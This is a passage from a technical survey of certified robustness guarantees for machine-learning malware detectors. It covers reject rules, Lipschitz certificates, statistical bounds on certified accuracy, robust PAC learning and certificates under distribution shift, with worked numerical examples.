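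If the defender blocks every rejected file, the rule is equivalent to lowering the toy detector's threshold from 3 to 1. But the guarantee covers only programs with a score of at least 3. The scanner would reject a malicious program with a score of 1 but accept it once a single added string lowered its score to 0. An edit no larger than ε can therefore get a malicious program past the scanner if the scanner rejected the original for lack of a certificate, rather than because the detector labelled it malicious.

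### Globally robust networks

In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) built rejection into the classifier. Their GloRo Nets have an additional output, ⊥, which means "no prediction". A network *F* is ε-globally robust if, for every pair of inputs at most ε apart, the two predictions agree or at least one of them is ⊥. A network can satisfy this definition for all inputs because a band of inputs with output ⊥ separates the regions with different labels.

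The construction uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. Let *yᵢ* be the network's score for class *i*, and let *Kᵢ* be an upper bound on the change in that score per unit of change in the input. If *j* is the class with the highest score, the score for ⊥ is

*y*⊥ = max over *i* ≠ *j* of [*yᵢ* + (*Kᵢ* + *Kⱼ*)ε].

This is the worst case within ε, in which the winning score falls and a rival score rises as fast as possible. If *y*⊥ is still below *yⱼ*, no rival can overtake the winner within ε, and the prediction is certified. For example, with a benign score of 5, a malicious score of 2 and both constants equal to 2, *y*⊥ is 4 at ε = 0.5, so the network outputs "benign". At ε = 1, *y*⊥ is 6, so the network rejects the input.

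GloRo Nets require a certificate for every label, so half the radius is enough. Leino and colleagues prove that certifying at ε/2 makes the network ε-globally robust. If two inputs with different labels were at most ε apart, their midpoint would lie within ε/2 of both and would need both labels, which is impossible. In the toy example with ε = 2, certifying only benign labels separates detected programs, at 3 or more, from accepted files, at −2 or less. Certifying both labels at radius 1 moves these limits to 5 and 0. The gap is 5 points either way, so using the smaller radius does not reduce it.

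*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) proves something similar for defences in general. Given a defence that may reject inputs and withstands attacks of size up to ε, one can construct a classifier that never rejects and withstands attacks of size up to ε/2 with the same error rate. The construction is too slow to use, but it suggests that letting a defence reject inputs does not make the problem much easier.

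Standard networks without attention layers all have some Lipschitz constant, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains, but ordinary training leaves its value unknown. Leino and colleagues bound it by multiplying the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a distance. For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, this bound exceeded ten million, which is useless for certification. GloRo training, which treats ⊥ as a wrong answer and so pushes the network towards smaller constants, reduced the bound to 15.8. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) points out that a loose bound still makes the network reject more points than necessary.

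The results show how many correct labels can be lost by rejecting inputs that the network cannot certify. The last column of the table gives the share of test images that the network labelled correctly but could not certify, which is the difference between the two columns before it.

| Images | ε | Accuracy before rejection | Correct and certified | Correct but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.3 | 99.0% | 95.7% | 3.3% |
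| MNIST | 1.58 | 97.0% | 62.8% | 34.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 77.0% | 58.4% | 18.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (more varied photographs) | 36/255 | 35.5% | 22.4% | 13.1% |

Certification takes very little compute because the bound is computed once, after training. GloRo certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds, while randomized smoothing took more than ten hours. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled Lipschitz-based certification to models with one to two billion parameters. However, these results are all for images, and in a feature-based malware detector the defender would still have to relate ε to real edits.

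The certifier's code also has to be correct. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found errors in the published GloRo implementation. For a network with manipulated weights, it reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were correctly classified and certified at ε = 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found changes within that distance that altered the label for 8,682 of the certified images. A second error was more relevant to a scanner because it depended only on the input. The code certified any input whose class scores were all equal, whatever the value of ε. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement and proved its code correct with a program verifier.

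### What the rule lets through

The rule doesn't help with programs that the detector misses from the start, such as file C in the toy example. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) give the extreme case of a classifier that gives every input the same label with the same 75% vote, so it certifies every input without detecting anything. They conclude that a certificate also doesn't reveal whether someone has tampered with the input, and that only a missing certificate is reliably informative. That seems slightly too pessimistic for this use, since a benign certificate rules out a small edit of a detected program.

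Certificates also don't cover edits larger than ε. If an attacker stops editing as soon as the label changes, the file ends up next to the decision boundary, with a radius close to 0. According to *Et Tu Certifications* (2023), a working system would probably inspect such a file further. The attacker can instead keep editing until the altered file gets its own certificate for the wrong label. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) demonstrated this on images, with large but inconspicuous changes that produced both a wrong label and a strong certificate. *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defenses with Ghost Certificates*, by Vo, Haq and colleagues, did it with imperceptible changes and obtained larger radii for the wrong class than for the right one. The certificates in these attacks can be valid because they apply to the altered image, not the original.

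Malware authors have less need to be inconspicuous. Huang and colleagues measured how much published attacks changed files from the Sleipnir2 collection. Two attacks on little-used header fields changed a median of 17 and 58 bytes, which a rule with ε = 128 would cover. The median was 17.2 KB for an attack that moves blocks of code, 34.7 KB for one that overwrites unused space and 2.1 MB for one that appends material from benign programs.

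### What the rule turns away

Published abstention rates understate how many files the reject rule would turn away. RS-Del abstained on at most 0.2% of Sleipnir2 files at deletion rates up to 99.5%, on 3.4% at 99.9%, and on just under 1% of VTFeed files. But RS-Del abstains only when it can't establish a majority, while the reject rule also turns away files that have a clear majority but a radius below ε.

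The certified accuracy gives a better idea of how many benign files the rule would reject. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, RS-Del's accuracy on Sleipnir2 was 96.5% and its certified accuracy at 128 bytes was 91%, so about 5.5% of all files had a correct label but too small a radius. Half of the test files were benign, so the rule could reject anywhere from zero to about 11% of benign files. Huang and colleagues had set the false alarm rate at 0.5%, and they note that users find frequent false alarms a nuisance. Even a few per cent would probably be too many to block outright, so the defender would need a slower second check, such as running the program in a closed environment.

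Lowering the share of malicious votes needed to flag a file gave malware much larger certificates, but it makes this much worse. With a threshold of 5%, no benign label can be certified against arbitrary edits of more than 10 bytes, so a rule with ε = 128 would reject every benign file. The defender has to choose which label gets the large certificates.

Nothing guarantees that the rejected files are mostly the unfamiliar ones. A radius measures how far a file is from a change of label, not how closely it resembles the training data, and a completely new kind of program may be far from the boundary on the benign side. *DRMD* (2025) addresses unfamiliarity more directly by training a detector that can reject a file on arrival because of uncertainty or drift, then using the rejected files for retraining. However, the decision to reject is learned and comes with no proof.

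Attackers can also cause rejections on purpose. In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, Lorenz and Kwiatkowska (2021) tampered with training so that networks lost much of their certified robustness. This shifts most of the checking to the fallback, which could be overwhelmed if it is a team of analysts.

### False certificates over many submissions

A smoothing certificate can be wrong with probability up to α, which Giri and colleagues set to 0.001 and Huang and colleagues to 0.05. Under the reject rule, a detected program with a small edit can get through only if the sample is misleading. This is unlikely for any one file, but an attacker can improve the odds by submitting many.

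Suppose that the per-file error is 0.001 and that an attacker makes 1,000 submissions, each with freshly drawn copies. The expected number of false certificates is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, and the probability of at least one is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

At an error of 0.05, 14 submissions are enough for a better than even chance of at least one wrongly issued certificate. These are worst-case figures, since α is only an upper limit on the error. The chance is far smaller for a file whose true vote falls far short of the certificate threshold, but an attacker would try to find borderline files.

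When the vote is large, a smaller α barely reduces the number of bytes certified. With α = 0.00001, the chance of any false certificate in 1,000 submissions is at most 1%. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, a unanimous vote of 4,000 copies certifies 137 bytes at both α = 0.05 and α = 0.00001, and 136 bytes at an α of one in a billion.

The attacker may not need different files. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who submits the same input repeatedly. If a randomized classifier labels it correctly with probability *q* each time, it is right on all *N* attempts with probability only *q*ᴺ. Reusing the same random seed for every prediction removes this advantage, because the same file always gets the same answer. However, an attacker who learns the seed could search in private for files on which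 that particular random sample is misleading, and α does not limit the error for files chosen this way. Deriving the seed from the file's contents and a secret key should prevent this, though each slightly different file would still give the attacker another chance. Chunk voting and Lipschitz bounds avoid the problem because they use no random copies.

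## From tested files to the population they were drawn from

A scanner can check whether a file has a certificate only when the file arrives. Before deployment, a defender wants to know what share of future files will get one. If the test files are a random sample of the programs the detector will scan, the defender can estimate that share with basic statistics.

### Confidence bounds on certified accuracy

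Let *p* be the chance that the detector labels a fresh draw correctly and certifies it at the chosen radius. Let *p̂* be the certified accuracy on *n* independent test files. Each test file either counts or does not, so estimating *p* is like estimating the bias of a coin from *n* tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives

*p* ≥ *p̂* − √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*)

with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of test files. If 910 of 1,000 files count and δ is 0.05, the term to subtract is √(2.996 / 2,000), or 0.039. So *p* is at least 87.1%, with 95% confidence.

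Hoeffding's inequality takes no account of the fact that results near 100% vary less than results near 50%. The exact binomial bound does. It is the value of *p* at which a result at least as good as the observed one has a probability of exactly δ. For 99 certified files out of 100, that means solving

*p*¹⁰⁰ + 100*p*⁹⁹(1 − *p*) = 0.05,

which gives *p* = 95.3%. The table compares the two bounds at 95% confidence.

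| Correct and certified | Hoeffding bound | Exact binomial bound |
|---|---|---|
| 910 of 1,000 | 87.1% | 89.4% |
| 99 of 100 | 86.8% | 95.3% |
| 100 of 100 | 87.8% | 97.0% |
| 59 of 59 | 84.1% | 95.0% |

Robinette and colleagues certified all 100 of their files for the 16-unit network at the smallest change, so the third row applies. A new file drawn from the same collection would have at least a 97% chance of being certified.

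This guarantee covers more than the test files' certificates do. If someone picks a program at random from D and edits it within the radius, the detector labels the result correctly with probability at least *p*, even if nobody has tested the original program.

The bound depends on conditions that are easy to break. The defender must fix the detector and the radius before looking at the test files. A defender who picks the best of 20 settings on the same 1,000 files has to divide δ by 20, which lowers the bound from 87.1% to 85.5%. The files must also be independent, which is doubtful for malware because collections contain many near copies. If the 1,000 files were 20 copies each of 50 programs, and copies always got the same result, *n* would effectively be 50 and the bound about 74%.

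Smoothing certificates need a further correction for their error probability α. If a share *q* of files get a correct label and a certificate, the share whose correct label is actually stable is at least (*q* − α)/(1 − α). At α = 0.05, the correction lowers 87.1% to 86.4%.

### What an average can hide

The 87% describes the population. It doesn't certify any particular new file, and the defender can't tell from it which files make up the other 13%. Suppose that one malware family makes up 9% of all files, and that the detector certifies everything except that family. Certified accuracy is then 91%, but the defender has no guarantee against attackers who use that family. Something like this may happen in practice, since Robinette and colleagues certified none of the five test images from each of two families.

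Five files are too few to say much about a family. If all five have certificates, the exact lower bound on the share of the family with certificates is only 55%, and if none do, the true share could still be as high as 45%. A defender who wants a lower bound of 95% for each of 25 families, with 95% confidence in all the bounds together, needs 122 files from every family and a certificate for each file. That is 3,050 files in total, while 59 are enough for the same bound on the whole population.

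A defender cannot test a detector against a malware family that is missing from the sample. A family that makes up 0.3% of malware has about a 5% chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000 malicious files.

### When robust training carries over to new files

A test set gives a bound for one finished detector. Learning theory deals with an earlier stage: if training produces a detector that resists every permitted edit of the training files, will it also resist edits of fresh draws? The usual framework is PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", in which a method must come close to the best achievable error with high probability, whatever the distribution. The quantity of interest here is the robust error,

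R(*f*) = the probability, for a file *x* with true label *y* drawn from D, that *f*(*x*′) ≠ *y* for some *x*′ in N(*x*).

A file with a correct label and a valid certificate for all of N(*x*) adds nothing to the robust error, so R(*f*) is at most 1 − *p*.

*PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) gave the first sample-size bounds. It replaces each detector with a "corrupted" one that gives a third output, "always wrong", for any file whose neighbourhood contains both labels. The ordinary error of the corrupted detector equals the robust error of the original, so most of the standard theory still applies.

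That theory measures the flexibility of a family of detectors by its VC dimension, the largest number of files to which the family can assign labels in every possible combination. Cullina and colleagues define an adversarial VC dimension *v* for the corrupted family. They prove that, with probability 1 − δ, choosing the detector with the lowest robust training error comes within τ of the best robust error in the family if the number of training files is at least

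*C*[*v* ln(*v*/τ) + ln(1/δ)] / τ²,

where *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on the problem.

Linear detectors compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. For them, *v* is the number of features plus one, the same as without an attacker, if the attacker can add any vector from a fixed, bounded, convex and symmetric set to the features. Edits to program files don't generally form such a set. For other detector families and other edits, the adversarial VC dimension can be arbitrarily larger or smaller than the ordinary one.

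Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, showed how badly robust training can fail. In their construction, every detector labels the original files correctly but gets a few particular variants wrong, which are its blind spots. No two detectors share a blind spot, which keeps the ordinary VC dimension at 1. Training can find a detector with no blind spots among variants of the training files, but those files carry no information about its blind spots among variants of other files.

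For any number of training files, Montasser and colleagues construct a family of this type and a distribution on which one member has zero robust error. Yet with probability at least 1/7, any method that must choose a single member of the family chooses one with robust error above 1/8. Perfect robustness on the training files therefore does not guarantee robustness on new ones, even for a family that is trivial to learn without an attacker.

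The construction also suggests taking a majority vote as a remedy. No two detectors share a blind spot, so the vote of any three is right everywhere. The vote is usually not in the family of detectors, and a learning method that may return a detector from outside the family is called "improper". Montasser and colleagues proved that an improper method can learn any family of finite VC dimension robustly, for any set of edits. But the number of files their method needed also grew with the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension with the roles of files and detectors swapped. The dual can be exponentially larger than the VC dimension. In February 2025, *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* still described the known bounds as exponential.

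Two papers removed the exponential term. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, August 2026) trained robust detectors on many random resamples of the data and took a majority vote. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, September 2026) used random subsets that include each training file with probability one half, and also obtained the best possible rate when no detector in the family is perfect. Learning against an attacker therefore needs no more data in the worst case than ordinary learning, up to constant factors.

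Hanneke and Shaeiri's argument is short when some detector in the family is perfectly robust. One training file is left out, and the detectors trained on subsets of the rest vote on its variants. If the vote mislabels a variant, at least half of those detectors mislabel it. Every detector whose subset includes the file labels the variant correctly, because robust training forces it to. So any detector that mislabels the variant was trained without the file. If the vote failed in this way for many files, the detectors would have to produce more patterns of errors than a family of low VC dimension can. It can fail for at most 60*v* files, however large the training set is.

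### The bounds at realistic sizes

The table applies these theorems to linear detectors, with τ and δ both at 0.05. It sets the unknown constants to 1, which is probably optimistic. The toy detector uses two measurements and has *v* = 3, while a linear detector on the 2,381 EMBER features has *v* = 2,382. For the 2019 result, the table sets the dual VC dimension *v*\* equal to *v*.

| Result | Perfectly robust detector assumed? | Sample-size term | Files, 2 features | Files, 2,381 features |
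|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cullina and colleagues | no | [*v* ln(*v*/τ) + ln(1/δ)] / τ² | 6,100 | 10.3 million |
| Montasser and colleagues | yes | [*vv*\* ln(*vv*\*/τ) + ln(1/δ)] / τ | 1,000 | 2.1 billion |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri | no | [*v* + ln(1/δ)] / τ² | 2,400 | 954,000 |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri | yes | [*v* + ln(1/δ)] / τ | 120 | 47,700 |

The BODMAS collection has 134,435 programs. Only the last row requires no more than that, and only because the constant is set to 1. With the factor of 60 from the proof, the bound on the expected robust error is 60 × 2,382 / 134,435, or 106%, which is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 100%. The factor is surely loose, but the last row also requires a linear detector that makes no robust errors, and nothing suggests that one exists for malware.

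The problem is worse for neural networks because their VC dimension is typically at least the number of parameters, as Dziugaite and Roy (2017) point out in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*. On the EMBER features, a first layer of only 57 units has more weights than BODMAS has programs.

The voting methods also require a lot of computation. Montasser proved that for some families the learner needs at least as many rounds of robust training as the dual VC dimension, however much data it has. For a VC dimension of 10, this can mean 2,047 rounds. Each round must find the detector with the fewest robust errors on its training files, taking every permitted edit into account. Ordinary adversarial training, which also trains on altered files found by an attack, only approximates this.

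PAC-Bayes bounds avoid counting parameters. They apply to a stochastic network, which draws its weights at random from a distribution *Q* each time it makes a prediction. The penalty depends on how far training has moved *Q* from a starting distribution *Q*₀, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(*Q*‖*Q*₀). Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*, combined this with Gaussian smoothing. If *r̂* is the share of training examples without a correct label and a certificate, averaged over the random weights, then with probability 1 − δ the robust error is at most the largest *r* for which

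kl(*r̂*, *r*) ≤ [KL(*Q*‖*Q*₀) + ln(2√*n*/δ)] / *n*.

Here kl(*r̂*, *r*) is the same divergence between two coins with biases *r̂* and *r*. If *r̂* is 10% on 60,000 training examples, the bound is about 14% when KL(*Q*‖*Q*₀) is 500 and about 76% when KL(*Q*‖*Q*₀) is 60,000. The formula does not include the number of parameters.

Mustafa and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bounds of this kind on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the bounds were barely worse than the results on separate test images. The CIFAR-10 network had 41 million parameters, and training it and computing the certificates took about 30 hours on eight A100 processors. The network did no better than guessing unless *Q*₀ was learned from data. The certificates cover small Euclidean changes to images, so the method would need a different form of smoothing to cover edits to programs.

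A defender with spare test files doesn't need this theory to estimate certified accuracy. The binomial bound holds for any detector, whatever its size or training method, and 1,000 files are enough to make it useful. PAC-Bayes bounds mainly help when data is so scarce that the defender wants to train on all of it. The theory's more practical lesson probably comes from the 2019 counterexample, which shows that robustness on the training set can't replace a separate test.

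### Sampling from a model of the inputs

A tester who has a generator of realistic inputs isn't limited to the files in a collection. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, used a probabilistic program that composes handwritten characters much as people do. They call the resulting property global robustness, but it describes the share of generated inputs on which the network is robust, not every input. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 generated characters are enough to estimate that share to within five percentage points with 95% confidence.

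For each character, Li and colleagues estimated the fraction of random perturbations within the radius that change the label, and counted the character as robust if that fraction was at most a threshold *t*. Such fractions can be far too small to measure by plain sampling, so they used multilevel splitting, which repeatedly keeps the perturbed copies closest to a change of label and generates new ones from them. This expresses a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. They used this method for 60 characters and predicted the fractions for the other 740 with a regression.

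The run took just under two hours on a desktop computer. About 95% of characters counted as robust at *t* = 10⁻⁵, 86% at 10⁻¹⁰ and 74% at 10⁻¹⁵. Hoeffding's inequality covers the error from drawing only 800 characters but not errors in the regression, so the percentages are estimates without the stated guarantee.

The threshold is a bigger problem for security. Suppose a malware detector fails on a file only if seven bytes at a fixed position take particular values. Random bytes would match those values about once in 7 × 10¹⁶ tries, so the file counts as robust even at *t* = 10⁻¹⁵, but an attacker who knows the values can write them in. *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) has a similar limitation, because its bounds concern the average over perturbations rather than the worst one.

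The method supplements a finite test set with an unlimited supply of new samples from a generator. For malware, this helps only if the generator reproduces the mix of programs the detector will receive. Otherwise the result is precise but describes the wrong population, and a smaller sample of real files would be more useful.

### Knowledge continuity

Distances between files are awkward to define, so Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity*, measure the distance between the values that two inputs produce in a hidden layer of the network. An input's volatility is the difference between its loss (a number for how wrong the prediction is) and another input's loss, divided by the distance between the two in that layer and averaged over other inputs. A network is knowledge continuous at level *c* if the average volatility of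 its inputs is below *c*.

Take a group *A* of inputs that makes up a share *a* of the population. For hidden layers with no limit on distance, the published bound concerns inputs within a distance *d* of *A*. The probability that the loss of such an input differs from that of other inputs by more than *h*, on average, is supposed to be at most

*cd* / [*h*(1 − *a*)].

This bound can fail for small groups. Suppose *A* is a malware family that makes up 1% of files, and the detector misclassifies every member, with a loss of 1. The other 99% of files have a loss of 0 and lie one unit away in the hidden layer. The average volatility is at most 1, so *c* can be just above 1. For *d* = 0.1 and *h* = 0.5, the formula gives about 20%. But the only files within 0.1 of the family are its own members, and their loss is 0.99 above the average, so the true probability is 100%. The proof needs a lower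 limit on how many files lie near *A*, and a small, isolated family may have hardly any files near it besides its own members.

Even a corrected bound would describe typical inputs. Sun and colleagues note that their definition ignores unusual inputs, even volatile ones, and an attacker's variant may well be unusual. The definition seems more useful in training. When they penalised volatility in a BERT model that classified film reviews, accuracy under one word-substitution attack rose from 47.9% to 75.1%. That is a good result for text, but it is experimental rather than guaranteed, and they did not test malware.

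### Verifying many neighbourhoods together

The remaining way to learn more from a test set is to enlarge it, but computing time often limits its size. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) presents BaVerLy, a tool that speeds up verification by handling similar inputs together. BaVerLy analyses each neighbourhood separately up to an intermediate layer, merges a small batch there, and tries to prove the label for the whole batch at once. If the proof fails, it separates out the input that seems to have caused the failure and continues with the others. It uses results from earlier batches to choose the size of the next one.

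On image classifiers, BaVerLy was 2.3 times as fast on average as checking inputs one by one, and up to 4.1 times as fast. In the time needed for 1,000 inputs, a tester could therefore check about 2,300, which narrows the Hoeffding margin from 3.9 to 2.6 percentage points. BaVerLy is also a complete verifier, so given enough time it always finds either a proof or a counterexample, and never leaves an input "unknown" because its analysis was too loose. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen say that there is no guarantee for unchecked neighbourhoods.

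### An attacker who keeps drawing

Suppose that a defender has done all this very well, and that only 1% of malware has no certificate. An attacker who can draw independent candidates from the same population doesn't have to accept the first one. The probability that at least one of *k* candidates is uncertified is

1 − 0.99ᵏ,

which reaches 95% at *k* = 299. A small uncertified share therefore gives much less protection against a patient attacker than it seems to.

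| Share without a certificate | Draws for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 13% | 22 |
| 9% | 32 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of files are uncertified, the defender needs to test 299 files without a failure. The attacker needs the same number of draws for a 95% chance of finding an uncertified file when the share is 1%. To show that the attacker's search would take ten times as long, the defender has to certify about ten times as many files without a failure. Collecting and analysing test files may well take more work than generating candidates.

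But an attacker may not be able to use every uncertified program. A program's label may be stable even though the analysis is too conservative to prove it. Or the label may change only for altered feature vectors that no working program could have. If only one uncertified program in ten can be edited to evade detection within the stated set of changes, the share of programs an attacker can use falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the attacker needs about 3,000 draws instead of 300.

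This reply doesn't help with malicious programs that the detector already labels benign. In the RS-Del result with 91% certified accuracy, wrong labels accounted for 3.5 of the remaining 9 percentage points.

It is hard to measure how many of the correctly labelled files could be changed into real programs that evade the detector. Known attacks give only a lower limit, since a better attack may succeed where they failed. A complete verifier gives an upper limit for the changes it models, because some of its counterexamples may not correspond to real programs.

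## Guarantees when the distribution of malware changes

A confidence bound on certified accuracy holds only while new files come from the same distribution D as the test files. Some researchers have proved bounds that hold for every distribution D′ within a stated distance ρ of D. Computing such a bound requires no files from D′, but the result depends heavily on the choice of ρ and of how to measure the distance.

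### Total variation

The total variation distance TV(D, D′) is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no files in common. "The detector labels the file correctly and certifies it" is one such event, so

certified accuracy on D′ ≥ certified accuracy on D − TV(D, D′).

The bound holds for any detector and any kind of certificate.

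Suppose certified accuracy is 91%, and then a new malware family appears and makes up 10% of all files, while the other 90% have the same mix as before. The total variation distance is 0.1, so the bound guarantees 81%. If the detector can't certify any file in the new family, actual certified accuracy is 0.9 × 91%, or 81.9%. The guarantee is slightly lower because it also covers the case where the new files replaced only certified ones.

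So the guarantee is correct and almost exact, even though no file in the new family is certified. The bound allows 19% of files to have no certificate, so it implies something about a particular family only if that family makes up more than 19% of files. The guarantee looks better when the new family is rarer. If the family had a 1% share, the bound would be 90%.

### Black-box models

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, used the Hellinger distance *H*, which compares the square roots of the two probabilities of each file:

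*H*² = ½ Σ (√D(*x*) − √D′(*x*))².

Their method treats the model as a black box. It needs a labelled sample from D, on which it measures the mean and variance of any bounded loss. For an error rate *e* on D and a Hellinger distance of at most ρ, let *k* = 1 − (1 − ρ²)². As long as *e* is at most 1 − *k*, their bound simplifies to

error on D′ ≤ *e* + 2√(*k*(1 − *k*)*e*(1 − *e*)) + *k*(1 − 2*e*).

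This bound applies to certified accuracy if every file that lacks a correct label or a certificate counts as an error, which makes *e* 9%. For the new family with a 10% share, *k* is exactly 0.1. The error is then at most 34.4%, so the guaranteed certified accuracy is only 65.6%, compared with 81% from total variation. The guarantee is weaker because it must also hold for many other distributions at the same Hellinger distance, including some in which the uncertified files already in circulation become more common.

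The Hellinger bound does better when the mix of existing programs changes slightly. If programs that make up half of all files become 20% more common and the rest become 20% rarer, the total variation distance is again 0.1, so the total variation bound guarantees 81%. Because *k* is only about 0.01, the Hellinger bound guarantees 84.4%.

Weber and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous guarantees of this kind for a large image classifier trained on ImageNet. They also generated 100,000 random changes in the mix of classes for a set of photographs and a set of reviews. Some of these changes included classes the model had never seen. The measured errors stayed within the bounds.

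### The Wasserstein certificate

Both of these distances treat two files that differ by one byte as unrelated. If every malware author added a byte, the total variation distance between old and new malware could be 1, even though the detector's labels might hardly change. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, reject total variation for this reason and use the Wasserstein distance. It uses a function *c*(*x*, *x*′) that measures the size of the change from *x* to *x*′. The distance W(D, D′) is the smallest average change per file, measured by *c*, needed to turn D into D′.

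Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, bounded the worst-case expected loss, which is the highest average loss on any D′ with W(D, D′) ≤ ρ. Nobody can check all these distributions one by one. Sinha and colleagues instead replace the loss ℓ with a penalised loss,

φ_γ(*x*) = max over *x*′ of [ℓ(*x*′) − γ*c*(*x*, *x*′)].

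Here an attacker may change *x* into anything but pays a price γ for each unit of cost. With probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ over the choice of *n* training files,

worst-case expected loss ≤ γρ + (1/*n*) Σ φ_γ(*x*ᵢ) + ε_*n*(*t*).

The first term is the penalty for using the attacker's whole budget, and the second is the average penalised loss on the training files. The third term accounts for sampling error. It shrinks as *n* grows but is larger for more flexible families of networks.

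The first two terms follow from the definition of φ_γ. If a file *x* becomes *x*′, its new loss is at most φ_γ(*x*) + γ*c*(*x*, *x*′). Averaged over the plan that minimizes the mean of *c*, the new loss is at most the mean of φ_γ plus γρ. This bound holds for every γ, so the defender can use the value that makes it lowest.

In the toy example, suppose that malware consists of A, B and C in equal parts, and that the loss is 1 if the detector misses a program and 0 otherwise. The cost is the total change in the two counts. A needs three units of change to evade detection, B needs one, and the detector already misses C. At γ = 1, the penalty for changing A or B is at least as large as the loss it adds, so the penalised losses are 0, 0 and 1, which average 1/3. With a budget of 1/3 of a unit per program, the bound is 1/3 + 1/3, so the detector misses at most two thirds of the malware. An attacker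 can reach this bound by using the whole budget to change B.

The table compares the two distances for three changes to this malware. The detector catches 67% of it beforehand.

| Change | Total variation | Detection it guarantees | Wasserstein | Detection it guarantees | Actual detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B drops one suspicious import | 0.33 | 33% | 0.33 | 33% | 33% |
| Every program adds one unused string | 1 | 0% | 1 | 11% | 67% |
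| C grows to 80%, A and B shrink to 10% each | 0.47 | 20% | 2.33 | 0% | 20% |

In the second row, the added strings change no labels, but the Wasserstein bound also has to cover a cleverer use of the same budget that would evade almost all detection. In the third row, malware authors switch to program C, which the detector has always missed. Total variation gives the exact result, while the Wasserstein bound is useless because C is so different from A and B.

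Sinha and colleagues tested their certificate on artificial data and on MNIST digits. When ρ matched the robustness achieved in training, the certificate was close to the worst loss they could find, but they left the sampling term out of their plots. They warned that the full bounds may be too large for security-critical uses. The penalised loss is easy to compute only for smooth networks and fairly small shifts.

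Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, build the sampling error into the set of distributions. They start with the training sample, allow a Wasserstein shift, and then allow a further change of up to κ in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The resulting set contains the true distribution except with probability at most

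e^(−κ*n*) (4/δ)^*m*,

where *m* is the number of balls of radius δ needed to cover the space of possible inputs, and δ depends on the size of the Wasserstein shift. The bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters in the network, but *m* grows exponentially with the dimension of the data.

The bound is meaningful only if *n* exceeds *m* ln(4/δ)/κ. Suppose programs filled a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and distance were the largest change in any coordinate. At δ = 0.1, covering the cube takes *m* = 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, balls. With κ = 0.1, the defender would need more than 360 million files, and malware probably needs more than ten dimensions. Liu and colleagues had more success with their training method, which reduced how much robustness on test data tends to decline late in training.

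### Smoothing for a whole population

Kumar and colleagues avoid both the smoothness requirement and the covering numbers. Their model replaces each input with a single randomly altered copy and labels that copy, without taking a vote. Let ψ(*d*) be an upper limit on the total variation distance between the copies of two inputs that are *d* apart. The chance of a correct label can then differ by at most ψ(*d*) between the two inputs. If ψ is concave, averaging over the cheapest plan gives

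accuracy on D′ ≥ accuracy on D − ψ(ρ).

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, an average shift of a quarter of σ lowers accuracy by at most ten percentage points. The method needs labelled examples from D and one noisy copy of each. Computing certificates from 100,000 samples of small photographs took about 25 seconds. Kumar and colleagues also guaranteed 87.1% accuracy under colour shifts of any size, using a model that uses one randomly chosen colour channel. The guarantee doesn't weaken as the shift grows, presumably because normalising the channel's brightness cancels any rescaling of the colours.

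The theorem also applies to RS-Del's random deletion, where *r* edits change the vote share by at most 1 − *p*ʳ. This limit is concave, so it can serve as ψ. At a deletion probability of *p* = 0.995, an average of 20 edited bytes per file lowers accuracy by at most 9.5 percentage points, even if the attacker concentrates the edits on the easiest files.

But a few very large edits can dominate an average. If 1% of files grew by 2.1 MB, the median increase that Huang and colleagues measured for the appending attack, the average edit would be 21,000 bytes and the bound would guarantee nothing. A bound based on total variation would limit the loss to one percentage point, because 99% of the files would be unchanged.

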